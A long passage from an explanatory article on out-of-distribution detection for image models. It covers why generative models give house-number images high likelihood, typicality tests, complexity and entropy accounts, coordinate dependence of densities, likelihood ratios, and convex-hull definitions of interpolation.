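p(z) = (2π)^(−D/2) · exp(−‖z‖² / 2),

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the centre. The squared distance ‖z‖² is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, each with an average of 1, so it is almost always close to 3,072. Samples therefore lie near radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4, and about 95% of them are between 54 and 57. At the centre, ‖z‖² = 0, so the density there is e^1536 times that of a typical sample, or about 10^667 times. Yet the chance of drawing a point within even half the typical radius is below 10^−424.

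The reason is that, in 3,072 dimensions, the volume of a thin shell grows as the 3,071st power of its radius. Near the centre, this volume grows much faster with radius than the density falls, and the two effects balance at a radius of about 55. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every run has about 600 heads because there are so many more such sequences.

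In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on the all-grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but none of the samples resemble it. They conjecture that deep generative models behave similarly, and that an OOD detector should check whether an image belongs to the region where the model's samples fall.

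The Gaussian is only an analogy for what happens inside Glow. In the 2018 experiments, house numbers had slightly lower values of log p_Z than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they did not lie unusually close to the centre of Glow's Gaussian. Their likelihood was higher because the stretching term more than made up the difference. But when the researchers trained a version that stretched every image equally, house numbers still had the higher likelihood. In that version they must lie closer to the centre than the photographs, since only log p_Z can differ.

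### The typical set and a test based on it

The *typical set* makes "the region where samples fall" precise. A batch of N images belongs to it if

| −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H(p) | ≤ ε, where H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

H(p) is the *entropy*, the average value of −log p over draws from the distribution, and ε is a chosen tolerance. If N is large enough, a batch of N independent draws satisfies the condition with probability greater than 1 − ε. A single high-dimensional image can behave like a large batch when its log-density is a sum of many independent terms. For the standard Gaussian with N = 1, the condition becomes ½ |D − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε. At D = 3,072 and ε = 100, about 99% of samples satisfy it, but the centre, z = 0, does not because the left-hand side there is 1,536.

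The test that Nalisnick and colleagues built on this definition has the following steps:

1. Estimate the entropy as the average of −log p over the training images.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from a held-out set, and record how far each batch's average −log p lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those distances.
4. Flag a new batch as OOD if its distance exceeds the threshold.

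Unlike the original rule, this test can reject images because their likelihood is too high. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches. It wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches at both sizes.

It did much worse on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but have different class names. Even with 150 images per batch, it flagged only about 20% of the batches. This is the experiment closest to the case of the unlisted animal, and it suggests that the likelihood contains little information about whether an ordinary photograph shows a new class. For Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images scored so similarly to new faces that their average score was closer to the entropy estimate than the new faces' average was. No threshold on this distance could separate the two sets.

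The result also depends on the model. With the PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST's images of clothing, the test flagged 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters, even with 25 images per batch. With the VAE trained on the same images, it flagged 99% with only two images per batch. The letters are therefore "typical" under one model but not the other.

### Image complexity

The typical set describes where samples fall, but it doesn't explain why house numbers get a high likelihood. Serrà and colleagues (2019) proposed that the reason is the low *complexity* of these images, measured by how far a standard program can compress them. An image with large even areas compresses to a small file. A generative model's likelihood can also be read as a file size, because a compression program based on the model would need about −log₂ p(x) bits to store x. Plain images should therefore tend to have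 both small files and high likelihoods.

Later work confirms the association. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports a strong relation between likelihood and PNG file size even within CIFAR-10. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026) shows that the held-out CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihoods are visually simple, while those with the lowest are complex. A likelihood threshold would therefore tend to reject a photograph of a dog in long, tangled grass before one of the same dog against a plain wall, even if both came from the validation set.

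Serrà and colleagues' remedy, as Bomatter and colleagues implement it, subtracts the compressed size from the model's own bit count:

S(x) = −L(x) − c(x),

where L(x) is the log-likelihood and c(x) the size of the PNG file, both in bits per dimension. A high score means that the model needs many more bits than the compression program does. This amounts to a likelihood ratio, with the compression program serving as a second model.

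### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem made a related argument about whole distributions, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take as their starting point. Let P be the training distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p_θ the model. Then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

With base-2 logarithms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p_θ) is the average number of extra bits needed to store images from Q using the model p_θ instead of Q itself. The left-hand side should be positive for likelihood to work as a detector. It is negative when P has so much more entropy than Q that the difference outweighs the model's poorer fit to Q.

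The 2018 figures show how this happens. A Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers. One trained on CIFAR-10 fit them worse, needing 2.389, about a third of a bit more. But the CIFAR-10 model needed 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it was trained on that dataset, so it still assigned the house numbers a higher density.

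Kim and Yoon tested the argument by adding random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy, but not to the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC of Glow's likelihood rose from a very low value to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. This fits the entropy explanation, but noise can also make the images a poorer match for the model and so raise KL(Q‖p_θ), and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Kim and Yoon's mathematical bound uses only the fact that the KL term can't be negative. They do point out that removing an image's content isn't enough to lower its likelihood, since earlier work found that collapsing images to a constant colour made the problem worse.

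### High density with little probability

Neither complexity nor entropy directly explains why the model never generates the images it scores highly. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this by the shape of the high-density region. If the region is thin enough, its density can be very high while its total probability is almost zero.

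Their example is a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussians. The "in" part has weight 1 − δ and is spread by σ in two directions and by a tiny amount ε in the third, like a sheet of paper. The "out" part has weight δ and is spread by σ in one direction and by ε in the other two, like a thread. The thread has a higher peak density than the sheet roughly when ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the thread's peak density is about 1,000 times the sheet's, yet only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

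The *local intrinsic dimension* at a point is the number of directions in which the model's distribution spreads out around it, which is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Kamkari and colleagues argue that house numbers lie on a surface of lower dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs do, so a model can give them a high density while assigning them almost no probability. This would also explain why the effect doesn't occur in reverse. If a model gave a high density to a region of *higher* dimension, that region would hold substantial probability, and the model would generate images from it.

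One of their results supports the distinction between density and probability particularly well. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than it gave to MNIST digits. Those samples come from the model's own distribution, so low likelihood can't be a reliable sign that an image is unlike what the model produces.

The argument shows that a thin region of high density is possible, but not why images of house numbers should lie in it. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier studies of flows, which found that these models mainly capture local features and correlations between neighbouring pixels. House numbers share many of those features with other photographs. Kamkari and colleagues only hypothesise that the same holds for other kinds of generative model.

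### Whether the two distributions overlap

These explanations are partly compatible, since simple images tend to have both low entropy and low intrinsic dimension. They differ on whether the model or the rule is at fault, and the answer depends on whether P and Q can produce the same images.

Kamkari and colleagues assume that CIFAR-10 images and house numbers lie on surfaces that don't meet. The correct density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is then zero or close to it, so the high value must be the model's error. Bomatter and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) also blame estimation error and reject the typical-set explanation. If the surfaces don't meet, the entropy formula can't be a complete explanation either. For a perfect model, KL(Q‖p_θ) would be infinite and no difference in entropy could outweigh it, so the formula doesn't explain why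 the real model fits house numbers so well.

If the supports overlap, even a perfect model can fail. Suppose Q consists only of the plainest pictures that P occasionally produces. These may lie where P is densest, so a detector that computed P's density exactly would still rank them as the least unusual. Le Lan and Dinh, cited by Kim and Yoon, showed that the paradox can arise with a perfect density model. Kamkari and colleagues regard detection as ill-posed in such cases, because the same image could have come from either distribution.

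The assumption of no overlap is plausible for house numbers, since a tight crop of a digit isn't a photograph of any CIFAR-10 class. It is much less plausible for the blurred dog, which could have been an ordinary out-of-focus photograph in ImageNet. Each account is probably right for some pairs of datasets. The experiments can't be used to choose between them in general, because samples alone don't show exactly where a distribution's support ends.

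### The problem in current models

Many recent image generators use *flow matching*, a different kind of flow from Glow. A network learns a velocity for every point and time, and following these velocities turns a sample of Gaussian noise into an image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use *rectified flow*, a version that trains on straight paths between noise and images. Running the process backwards turns an image back into noise, and adding up the expansion and contraction along the way gives the image's likelihood.

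Bomatter and colleagues trained such models on three datasets and compared several scores. The table gives the AUROC for single images.

| Training set | OOD set | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
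| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The likelihood column shows that the paradox persists after the change of model. The value of 0.105 means that a random image of a house number has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in about nine comparisons out of ten. However, these models all worked with images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the results don't establish how the largest generators behave.

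Typicality and the complexity correction both help with the famous pair in the first row. On faces against house numbers, however, the correction did even worse than the plain likelihood, and on faces against CIFAR-10 it turned a moderately useful score into a misleading one. Complexity affects the likelihood, but subtracting a PNG file's size doesn't reliably remove that effect. Typicality has a different weakness. It most strongly flagged plain pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, because their likelihoods were unusually high for that dataset.

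The last column shows results for Bomatter and colleagues' own method, Signal in the Noise. It maps an image back to its noise and tests whether the 3,072 resulting values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic measures whether the values have the right bell-shaped distribution, and another measures regular patterns among them. The method converts each statistic to a percentile among in-distribution images and uses the larger percentile as the score. This extends the idea of typicality, since a sample should be ordinary in every respect, not only in its density.

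It had the best score for five of the six pairs, although 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against faces is still weak. Bomatter and colleagues had shrunk the faces to CIFAR-10's size, which made the task harder but fairer. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on the same pair was 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces, but 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images instead. The higher score apparently came from detecting the blur that enlargement adds.

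When Bomatter and colleagues applied Gaussian blur to CIFAR-10 test images, likelihood usually ranked the blurred images as more in-distribution than the sharp ones, with an AUROC of 0.20. Its AUROC for added Gaussian noise was 1.00. By this measure, blurring the image of the dog would probably have made it more in-distribution. The noise test scored 0.75 on blur and averaged 0.85 over 19 kinds of corruption, compared with 0.59 for likelihood. But it also flagged some CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the model had failed to turn those areas into proper Gaussian noise.

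Kamkari and colleagues' remedy accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. They report that it matches or outperforms the best earlier methods using the same models. Bomatter and colleagues think estimating the dimension requires too much computation for modern flow-matching models.

Kim and Yoon instead add noise to every incoming image before Glow scores it. A separate network, trained on a large image collection, finds the most similar training image, and the less similar the match, the more noise they add. They report that this restored the expected order across ten pairs of datasets. It worked about equally well when they gave Glow only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about whether the image is in-distribution comes from the other network's measure of similarity.

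## Why density depends on coordinates and on a second distribution

In some explanations, house numbers get high likelihood because the model fits its training images badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, rule out this possibility by assuming a model whose density is exactly right everywhere. They argue that even this model doesn't determine which inputs are outliers, because a density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Their argument holds in one dimension as well as in 3,072, so it doesn't rely on the odd geometry of high-dimensional space.

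### Regions that hold 95% of the probability

One common way to define outliers is to choose a region that holds most of the probability, say 95%, and count everything outside it as an outlier. Infinitely many regions qualify. For a standard Gaussian, three of them are:

- |x| < 1.96, which leaves out both tails
- x < 1.645, which leaves out only the upper tail
- |x| > 0.063, which leaves out a narrow strip around the peak

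The third region leaves out the area around the peak, which looks absurd in one dimension, but the typical set of a high-dimensional Gaussian leaves it out too. All three regions hold 95% of the probability, so probability alone is not enough to choose between them. A density threshold selects the smallest region that holds 95%, but "smallest" refers to length, area or volume, which depend on the coordinates.

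### How a change of coordinates changes the density

Suppose an invertible function f re-describes each data point x as z = f(x). The density of the re-described point is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |det(∂f/∂x)|⁻¹.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together, as in a normalizing flow. In one dimension, the Jacobian determinant is the slope of f.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, and describe the same data in two other ways.

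| Coordinate | Slope | Density | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| z = x² | 2x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z = x⁴ | 4x³ | 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.62 |

In the original coordinate x, the point 0.9 has nine times the density of the point 0.1. With z = x², the two points have equal density, and with z = x⁴, the point 0.1 has 81 times the density of the point 0.9. The data are the same throughout, and anyone who knows z can recover x. The probability of a region doesn't change either. For instance, x falls between 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 17% whichever coordinate is used. But a detector that rejects the 5% of cases with the lowest density would reject x below 0.224 if it used the density of x, and x above 0.975 if it used the density of x⁴.

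Under fairly weak conditions, some change of coordinates makes every point equally dense. For a single number, it is the cumulative distribution function, which is x² in the example. For an image, you replace the first pixel value by its cumulative probability, then the second by its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The results fill a cube with density 1 everywhere, so density can't rank any image below another. The typicality test doesn't help, since every log-density equals the average. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible map that changes only one coordinate can give each point a density equal to its score.

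Familiar changes of coordinates can have large effects too. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the centre is the densest point, although samples lie about 55 units away. If you describe each point by its distance r from the centre and a set of angles, this change multiplies the density by r^3071 and a factor that depends on the angles. The density is then zero at the centre and, in any given direction, highest near r = 55, where the samples are.

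Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, measured how log-density changes when colours are described by hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of red, green and blue. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, the switch lowered log-density by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, whatever the model. The difference in log-density between two of these images can therefore change by up to 1.58 bits per dimension, more than the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment.

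*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) points out that a linear map preserves the density ranking because it stretches space equally everywhere. The usual step of subtracting the mean from each pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation therefore preserves the ranking too.

### Whether the answer should survive re-description

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, an anomaly detector should give the same answer under any continuous, invertible change in how the data is represented. They argue by analogy with classification. An image is only one way to record a scene, and a photograph of a beagle still shows a beagle after someone converts its colours to HSV. They reason that if the conversion doesn't change the correct label, it shouldn't change whether the photograph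 is an outlier.

This is convincing for colour formats, since a safety claim shouldn't depend on which format an engineer used, but less convincing for arbitrary functions. In classification, the training labels stay attached to the images however they are re-described, so they still show which images contain beagles. An unsupervised detector has no labels, and the principle also prevents it from relying on which images are close together.

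Another of their theorems shows how demanding the principle is. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can swap any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The construction maps the data to a uniform cube, rotates a small area by half a turn around the midpoint of the two points, fades the rotation out towards the edge, and then undoes the first map. A detector that uses only the distribution must accept the same region before and after the swap, but the principle requires the two points to exchange answers. Both conditions can hold only if the two points already had the same answer. Since this applies to every pair, the detector must accept every interior point or reject every one.

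The principle therefore can't be a guide to using the density better, because it rules out every useful detector based only on the distribution. A detector needs further information. People who think pixel distances are meaningful can reject the principle and supply that information through their choice of coordinates, but they then have to justify that choice. Le Lan and Dinh complain that papers on density-based detection rarely justify theirs.

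### Images stored as whole numbers

An 8-bit image is one of finitely many possible images, so it can have a probability instead of a density. Relabeling the images doesn't change their probabilities, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply directly to this case. However, someone still has to decide which inputs to store as the same value, which is similar to choosing coordinates.

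Suppose we round x from the earlier example to ten levels of equal width. The level containing 0.1 has probability 0.03, and the level containing 0.9 has probability 0.19. If we instead use ten levels of equal width in x⁴, the levels containing x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 have probabilities 0.32 and 0.06, so the ranking reverses again.

Le Lan and Dinh generate an image in which nearly all pixels are some shade of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white specks as unusual. But the black pixels are spread over about 1,000 shades, so each shade is about as rare as white. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey. If the image format stored all the blacks as one colour, white would be about a thousand times rarer than black.

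The same thing happens with whole photographs. Because of sensor noise, one view of a dog on a lawn could produce a vast number of slightly different files, each with a tiny share of the view's probability. The grey square has no sensor noise, so its probability isn't split this way. We therefore learn little about how common dogs on lawns are by comparing the probabilities of the two files.

### Pixels and learned features as preferred coordinates

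The argument for using pixels as coordinates is that the classifier receives them. But pixel values reflect many earlier decisions. Le Lan and Dinh mention downsampling, high-dynamic-range processing, and the tuning of film and sensors to the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for calibrating colour. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) add that distances between pixel values often don't match differences in content. Shifting a picture sideways can move it far in pixel space without changing what it shows.

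One proposal is to estimate density over learned features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image before its final answer. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data step by step, gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images when it was fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels. A diffusion model fitted to features from a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

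They then treated ImageNet as ID and computed likelihoods in the features of three encoder networks trained on unlabeled images. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD datasets and the AUROC for one of them, iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

| Encoder | Images it learned from | Average AUROC | AUROC on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 0.638 | 0.414 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.867 |
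| DINOv2 | LVD-142M, a larger collection | 0.932 | 0.993 |

MAE and DINO have the same architecture, learned from the same dataset and produce 768 numbers per image. They differ only in how they were trained, yet that changed the iNaturalist result from worse than guessing to fairly good. "Learned features" can therefore refer to different sets of coordinates. Unlike an invertible change of coordinates, the encoders also discard information. If an encoder gives the blurred dog nearly the same features as the held-out dog, no density over those features can separate them.

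Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had mixed results with features from ResNet-18 classifiers. Against OOD sets that resemble the training data, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.873 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.522 for ImageNet-200. They suggest that their diffusion model may have been too small for 200 classes. This is plausible, since a simple Gaussian on the same features scored 0.709. But Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies to features, even ones that contain only relevant information, because stretching them along their own axes can still change the density ranking.

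### Comparing the input with a second distribution

A density ratio avoids the problem with coordinates. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace this approach to Bishop's 1994 paper on novelty detection, which treated OOD detection as a choice between two distributions. Let p_in be the density of ID inputs, p_out the density of OOD inputs, and α the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

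P(OOD | x) = α p_out(x) / (α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α R(x))),

where R(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is the *likelihood ratio*. The input affects the answer only through R(x), and a higher ratio always means a higher probability of being OOD. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, thresholding R also catches the most OOD inputs for any given rate of false alarms. It therefore gives the highest possible AUROC for these two distributions.

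Zhang and Wischik illustrate this with a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Take p_in = N(0, 1) and p_out = N(0, 0.1²), so the OOD values have a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 0, p_in is at its peak of 0.399, but p_out is 3.99, so the ratio favours OOD by 10 to 1. In general,

R(x) = 10 · exp(−49.5x²),

which falls to 1 at |x| ≈ 0.22. Closer to zero, the ratio favours OOD, and further away it favours ID. A detector that treats low p_in as a sign of OOD has an AUROC of 0.063 here, while the ratio has an AUROC of 0.937. The density of the ID data is exactly right in both cases. Zhang and Wischik conclude that nothing is paradoxical about OOD data with a high likelihood. They accept low density as a reason to call a point an outlier, but distinguish this from detecting OOD data.

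The probability that an input is OOD also depends on α, the fraction of all inputs that are OOD. If half of all inputs are OOD, an input at x = 0 is OOD with probability 91%. If only 1% are, that probability is 9%, and the best guess for every input is ID.

A change of coordinates divides p_in and p_out by the same determinant at each point, so their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example with p_in(x) = 2x, suppose OOD values are uniform on [0, 1]. At x = 0.1, the ratio p_out/p_in is 1/0.2 = 5. With z = x⁴, p_out becomes 250 and p_in becomes 50 at that point, so the ratio is still 5.

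Kasieczka and colleagues, who want to find unusual particle collisions, tested this on simulated data. Each point had two coordinates, drawn from N(0, 1) for ordinary points and N(1, 1) for anomalies. A flow and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, both detected the anomalies reasonably well. Both failed after the researchers replaced each coordinate with its cumulative probability. When the researchers used tanh(x + 2) instead, both methods systematically removed anomalies rather than selecting them. A classifier trained to separate ordinary points from a mixture with 10% anomalies performed equally well in all three versions. The classifier in effect estimates a likelihood ratio, but it needed a training set that contained anomalies.

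### How methods choose the OOD distribution

Using the ratio requires specifying p_out, and there is no safe default. If a detector wrongly rejects 5% of ID images, the ID images it accepts form a distribution that differs from p_in. If that distribution is p_out, the detector accepts every image drawn from it. Le Lan and Dinh cite a related result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that no test can beat random chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

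Using density alone also amounts to choosing a p_out, and the choice depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues show that a density threshold gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates, since R is then proportional to 1/p_in. In the running example, a density threshold on z = x⁴ is the best test if OOD values have density 4x³ in x, which puts most of them near 1. For images, a uniform distribution over pixel values produces static. This may be why likelihood easily rejected random pixels in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment but accepted house numbers.

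Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, created the second distribution by adding noise to images. They trained one PixelCNN++ model on ordinary images and a second, "background" model on copies with randomly chosen pixel values replaced. Replacing 10–20% of the values worked well in most of their experiments. They assume that an image's likelihood is the product of a background part and an object part, and that the noise destroys mainly the object. If both models fit the background equally well, the background part cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods.

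For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.095 with likelihood to 0.931 with the ratio. For clothing against handwritten digits, it rose from 0.089 to 0.973. Ren and colleagues treat pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so continuous densities don't fully explain likelihood's low AUROCs. They chose the amount of noise using other OOD images, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10. Dauncey and colleagues point out that the ratio still depends on coordinates through this noise, because what counts as a uniformly random pixel value depends on how the colours are described.

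It isn't obvious why this works, since house numbers don't look like noisy photographs of animals, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees the best result only when the OOD images come from p_out. In theory, a classifier trained to separate the original images from the noisy ones should estimate the same ratio. Ren and colleagues tested such a classifier on clothing against digits, and its AUROC was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that its features were good for detecting noise but didn't carry over to digits. The success of their method must therefore depend partly on how the two PixelCNN++ models behave on images unlike anything in either training set.

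Zhang and Wischik identify an implicit p_out in several other methods. For example, Serrà and colleagues subtract an image's compressed file size from the model's bit count, which treats images that compress well as likely to be OOD. Other methods use a collection of real outliers as a substitute for p_out. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this because the true p_out would have to represent every class missing from the training data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) acknowledges that such substitutes reflect people's subjective understanding of what counts as OOD.

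Zhang and Wischik even express classifier uncertainty as a likelihood ratio. If H(x) is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, thresholding H is equivalent to a ratio test with p_out(x) proportional to e^H(x) · p_in(x). They don't know what images from this distribution would look like. The same construction works for almost any score, so writing a method as a likelihood ratio doesn't show that the method is good. For that, the implied p_out also has to resemble the inputs the system will receive.

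Dauncey and colleagues avoid both the coordinate problem and an explicit p_out by measuring how strongly an image would change the model's parameters if training continued on it. This is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't contain the parameters, so the gradient stays the same. With a diffusion model and batches of five images, their score had an average AUROC of 0.90 over 20 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.76 for typicality. But the gradient depends on how the designers parametrized the model, and Dauncey and colleagues prove only that rescaling whole layers leaves their score unchanged. Here, the model's design supplies the extra information that the swap argument requires.

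Even with p_in fixed, whether the example images count as in-distribution can depend more on p_out than on the images themselves. If p_out consists of random static, the blurred dog and the unlisted animal both look in-distribution. If it consists of out-of-focus photographs, the blurred dog may become OOD while a sharp photograph of the unlisted animal doesn't. If it consists of photographs of animals outside the 1,000 classes, the unlisted animal could become OOD while the blurred dog doesn't.

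## Convex hulls, supports and data manifolds

Some definitions treat an image as in-distribution if it falls inside a region around the training data, even if few training images are near it. The region can be the convex hull of the training images, the support of the training distribution, or a thin surface called the data manifold. Unlike a likelihood ratio, these definitions don't require a second distribution.

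### Weighted averages of the training images

The *convex hull* of the training images x₁, …, x_N is the set of all weighted averages w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The hull of two images is the line segment between them, and its midpoint looks like a double exposure. Researchers often call a prediction *interpolation* if the input lies inside the hull and *extrapolation* if it lies outside, and they expect models to be more reliable inside.

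Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, 2021) argue that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of those N points tends, as d grows, to 1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 52 the threshold is about 1.29 million points, slightly more than ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, it is about 10^459. These figures are rough because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

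The true requirement for a single new point x is even higher. If x is a weighted average of training points, at least one training point y must satisfy x·y ≥ ‖x‖², since otherwise no average could equal x. For a given y, the points x that satisfy this fill a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to y. Its volume is at most 2^−d of the large ball's, so the probability that x lies in the hull is at most N/2^d. With ImageNet's N and d = 52, that is less than one in three billion. The threshold 2^(d/2)/d seems to apply to a different event, where at least one of the N points lies in the hull of the others.

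Photographs aren't uniform draws from a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. They varied the number of pixel values by cutting out small central patches or shrinking the images, and the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as that number rose. They then repeated the test with 10, 20 or 30 features picked at random from the 512 that a ResNet-18 network computes for each image. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images inside the hull.

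| Features used | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 1% |

An image outside the hull in 30 of the 512 features is also outside it in all 512, because dropping features can move a point into the hull but not out of it.

Trained features are far more useful for recognising objects than those of an untrained network, yet the two columns are almost the same. This supports Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion that hull membership doesn't indicate how well a model generalises. This doesn't mean models can handle every image outside the hull. Random static and the held-out dog both lie outside it, so hull membership doesn't distinguish them.

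### How far outside the hull test images lie

Distance to the convex hull of the training images might separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured this distance by searching for the weighted average of the training images closest to each test image. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull.

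For CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the training images' hull, in straight-line distance between pixel values. That is about a quarter of the hull's width, since the two most distant training images were 13,621 apart. An average pair of training images was 4,838 apart, and the closest pair was 701 apart. Random points in the same space lay much farther from their own hull, so the test images are related to the training images even though they fall outside the hull.

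Test images are also far enough outside the convex hull of the training set that moving one to the nearest point of the hull visibly changed the object it showed. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) uses this finding to answer the objection that test images fall outside only because of a technicality of high-dimensional space.

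Yousefzadeh also trained small networks on points in a plane. Networks with enough neurons separated the training points perfectly, but they could divide the area outside the hull quite differently depending on how he trained them. Fitting the training data therefore doesn't determine a network's outputs outside the hull, where the test images are. This helps explain why the training method matters for generalisation, but not how far outside the hull a model stays reliable. In the later *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited" and distinguishes extrapolation within a model's scope from extrapolation beyond it. The hull can't define that scope, because pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

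The grey square illustrates the opposite problem, because it is probably inside ImageNet's hull or very near it, while the held-out dog is almost certainly outside. Averaging thousands of photographs cancels most of their detail and leaves something close to an even grey.

### The hull in curved coordinates

Hull membership also depends on how we describe the data. Suppose the training points lie on a circle. A new point on the circle is never a weighted average of the others, so it is outside their hull. If we describe each point by its angle instead, a new point between two training points is inside the hull. Stretching or rotating the whole space doesn't change which points are inside the hull, but bending it can.

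Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used this point to reply to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He used an autoencoder to compress the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Four or eight were enough for the original classifier to keep nearly all its accuracy on the reconstructed features. With up to eight numbers, almost all test images were inside the hull, and with 16, about half were.

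Yousefzadeh had found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training set, even when a network reduces the images to 64 features, and found no sign of a space in which they would lie inside. The two results are compatible, because the autoencoder bends the feature space as well as reducing its dimensions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that most predictions are probably close to interpolation on a curved surface and extrapolation from the convex hull at the same time. But in a space of only four dimensions, tens of thousands of training points will surround most new points, so being inside the hull there is weak evidence that an image is familiar. Bonnasse-Gahot tested only the ordinary test sets, which leaves open how many unfamiliar images would also fall inside.

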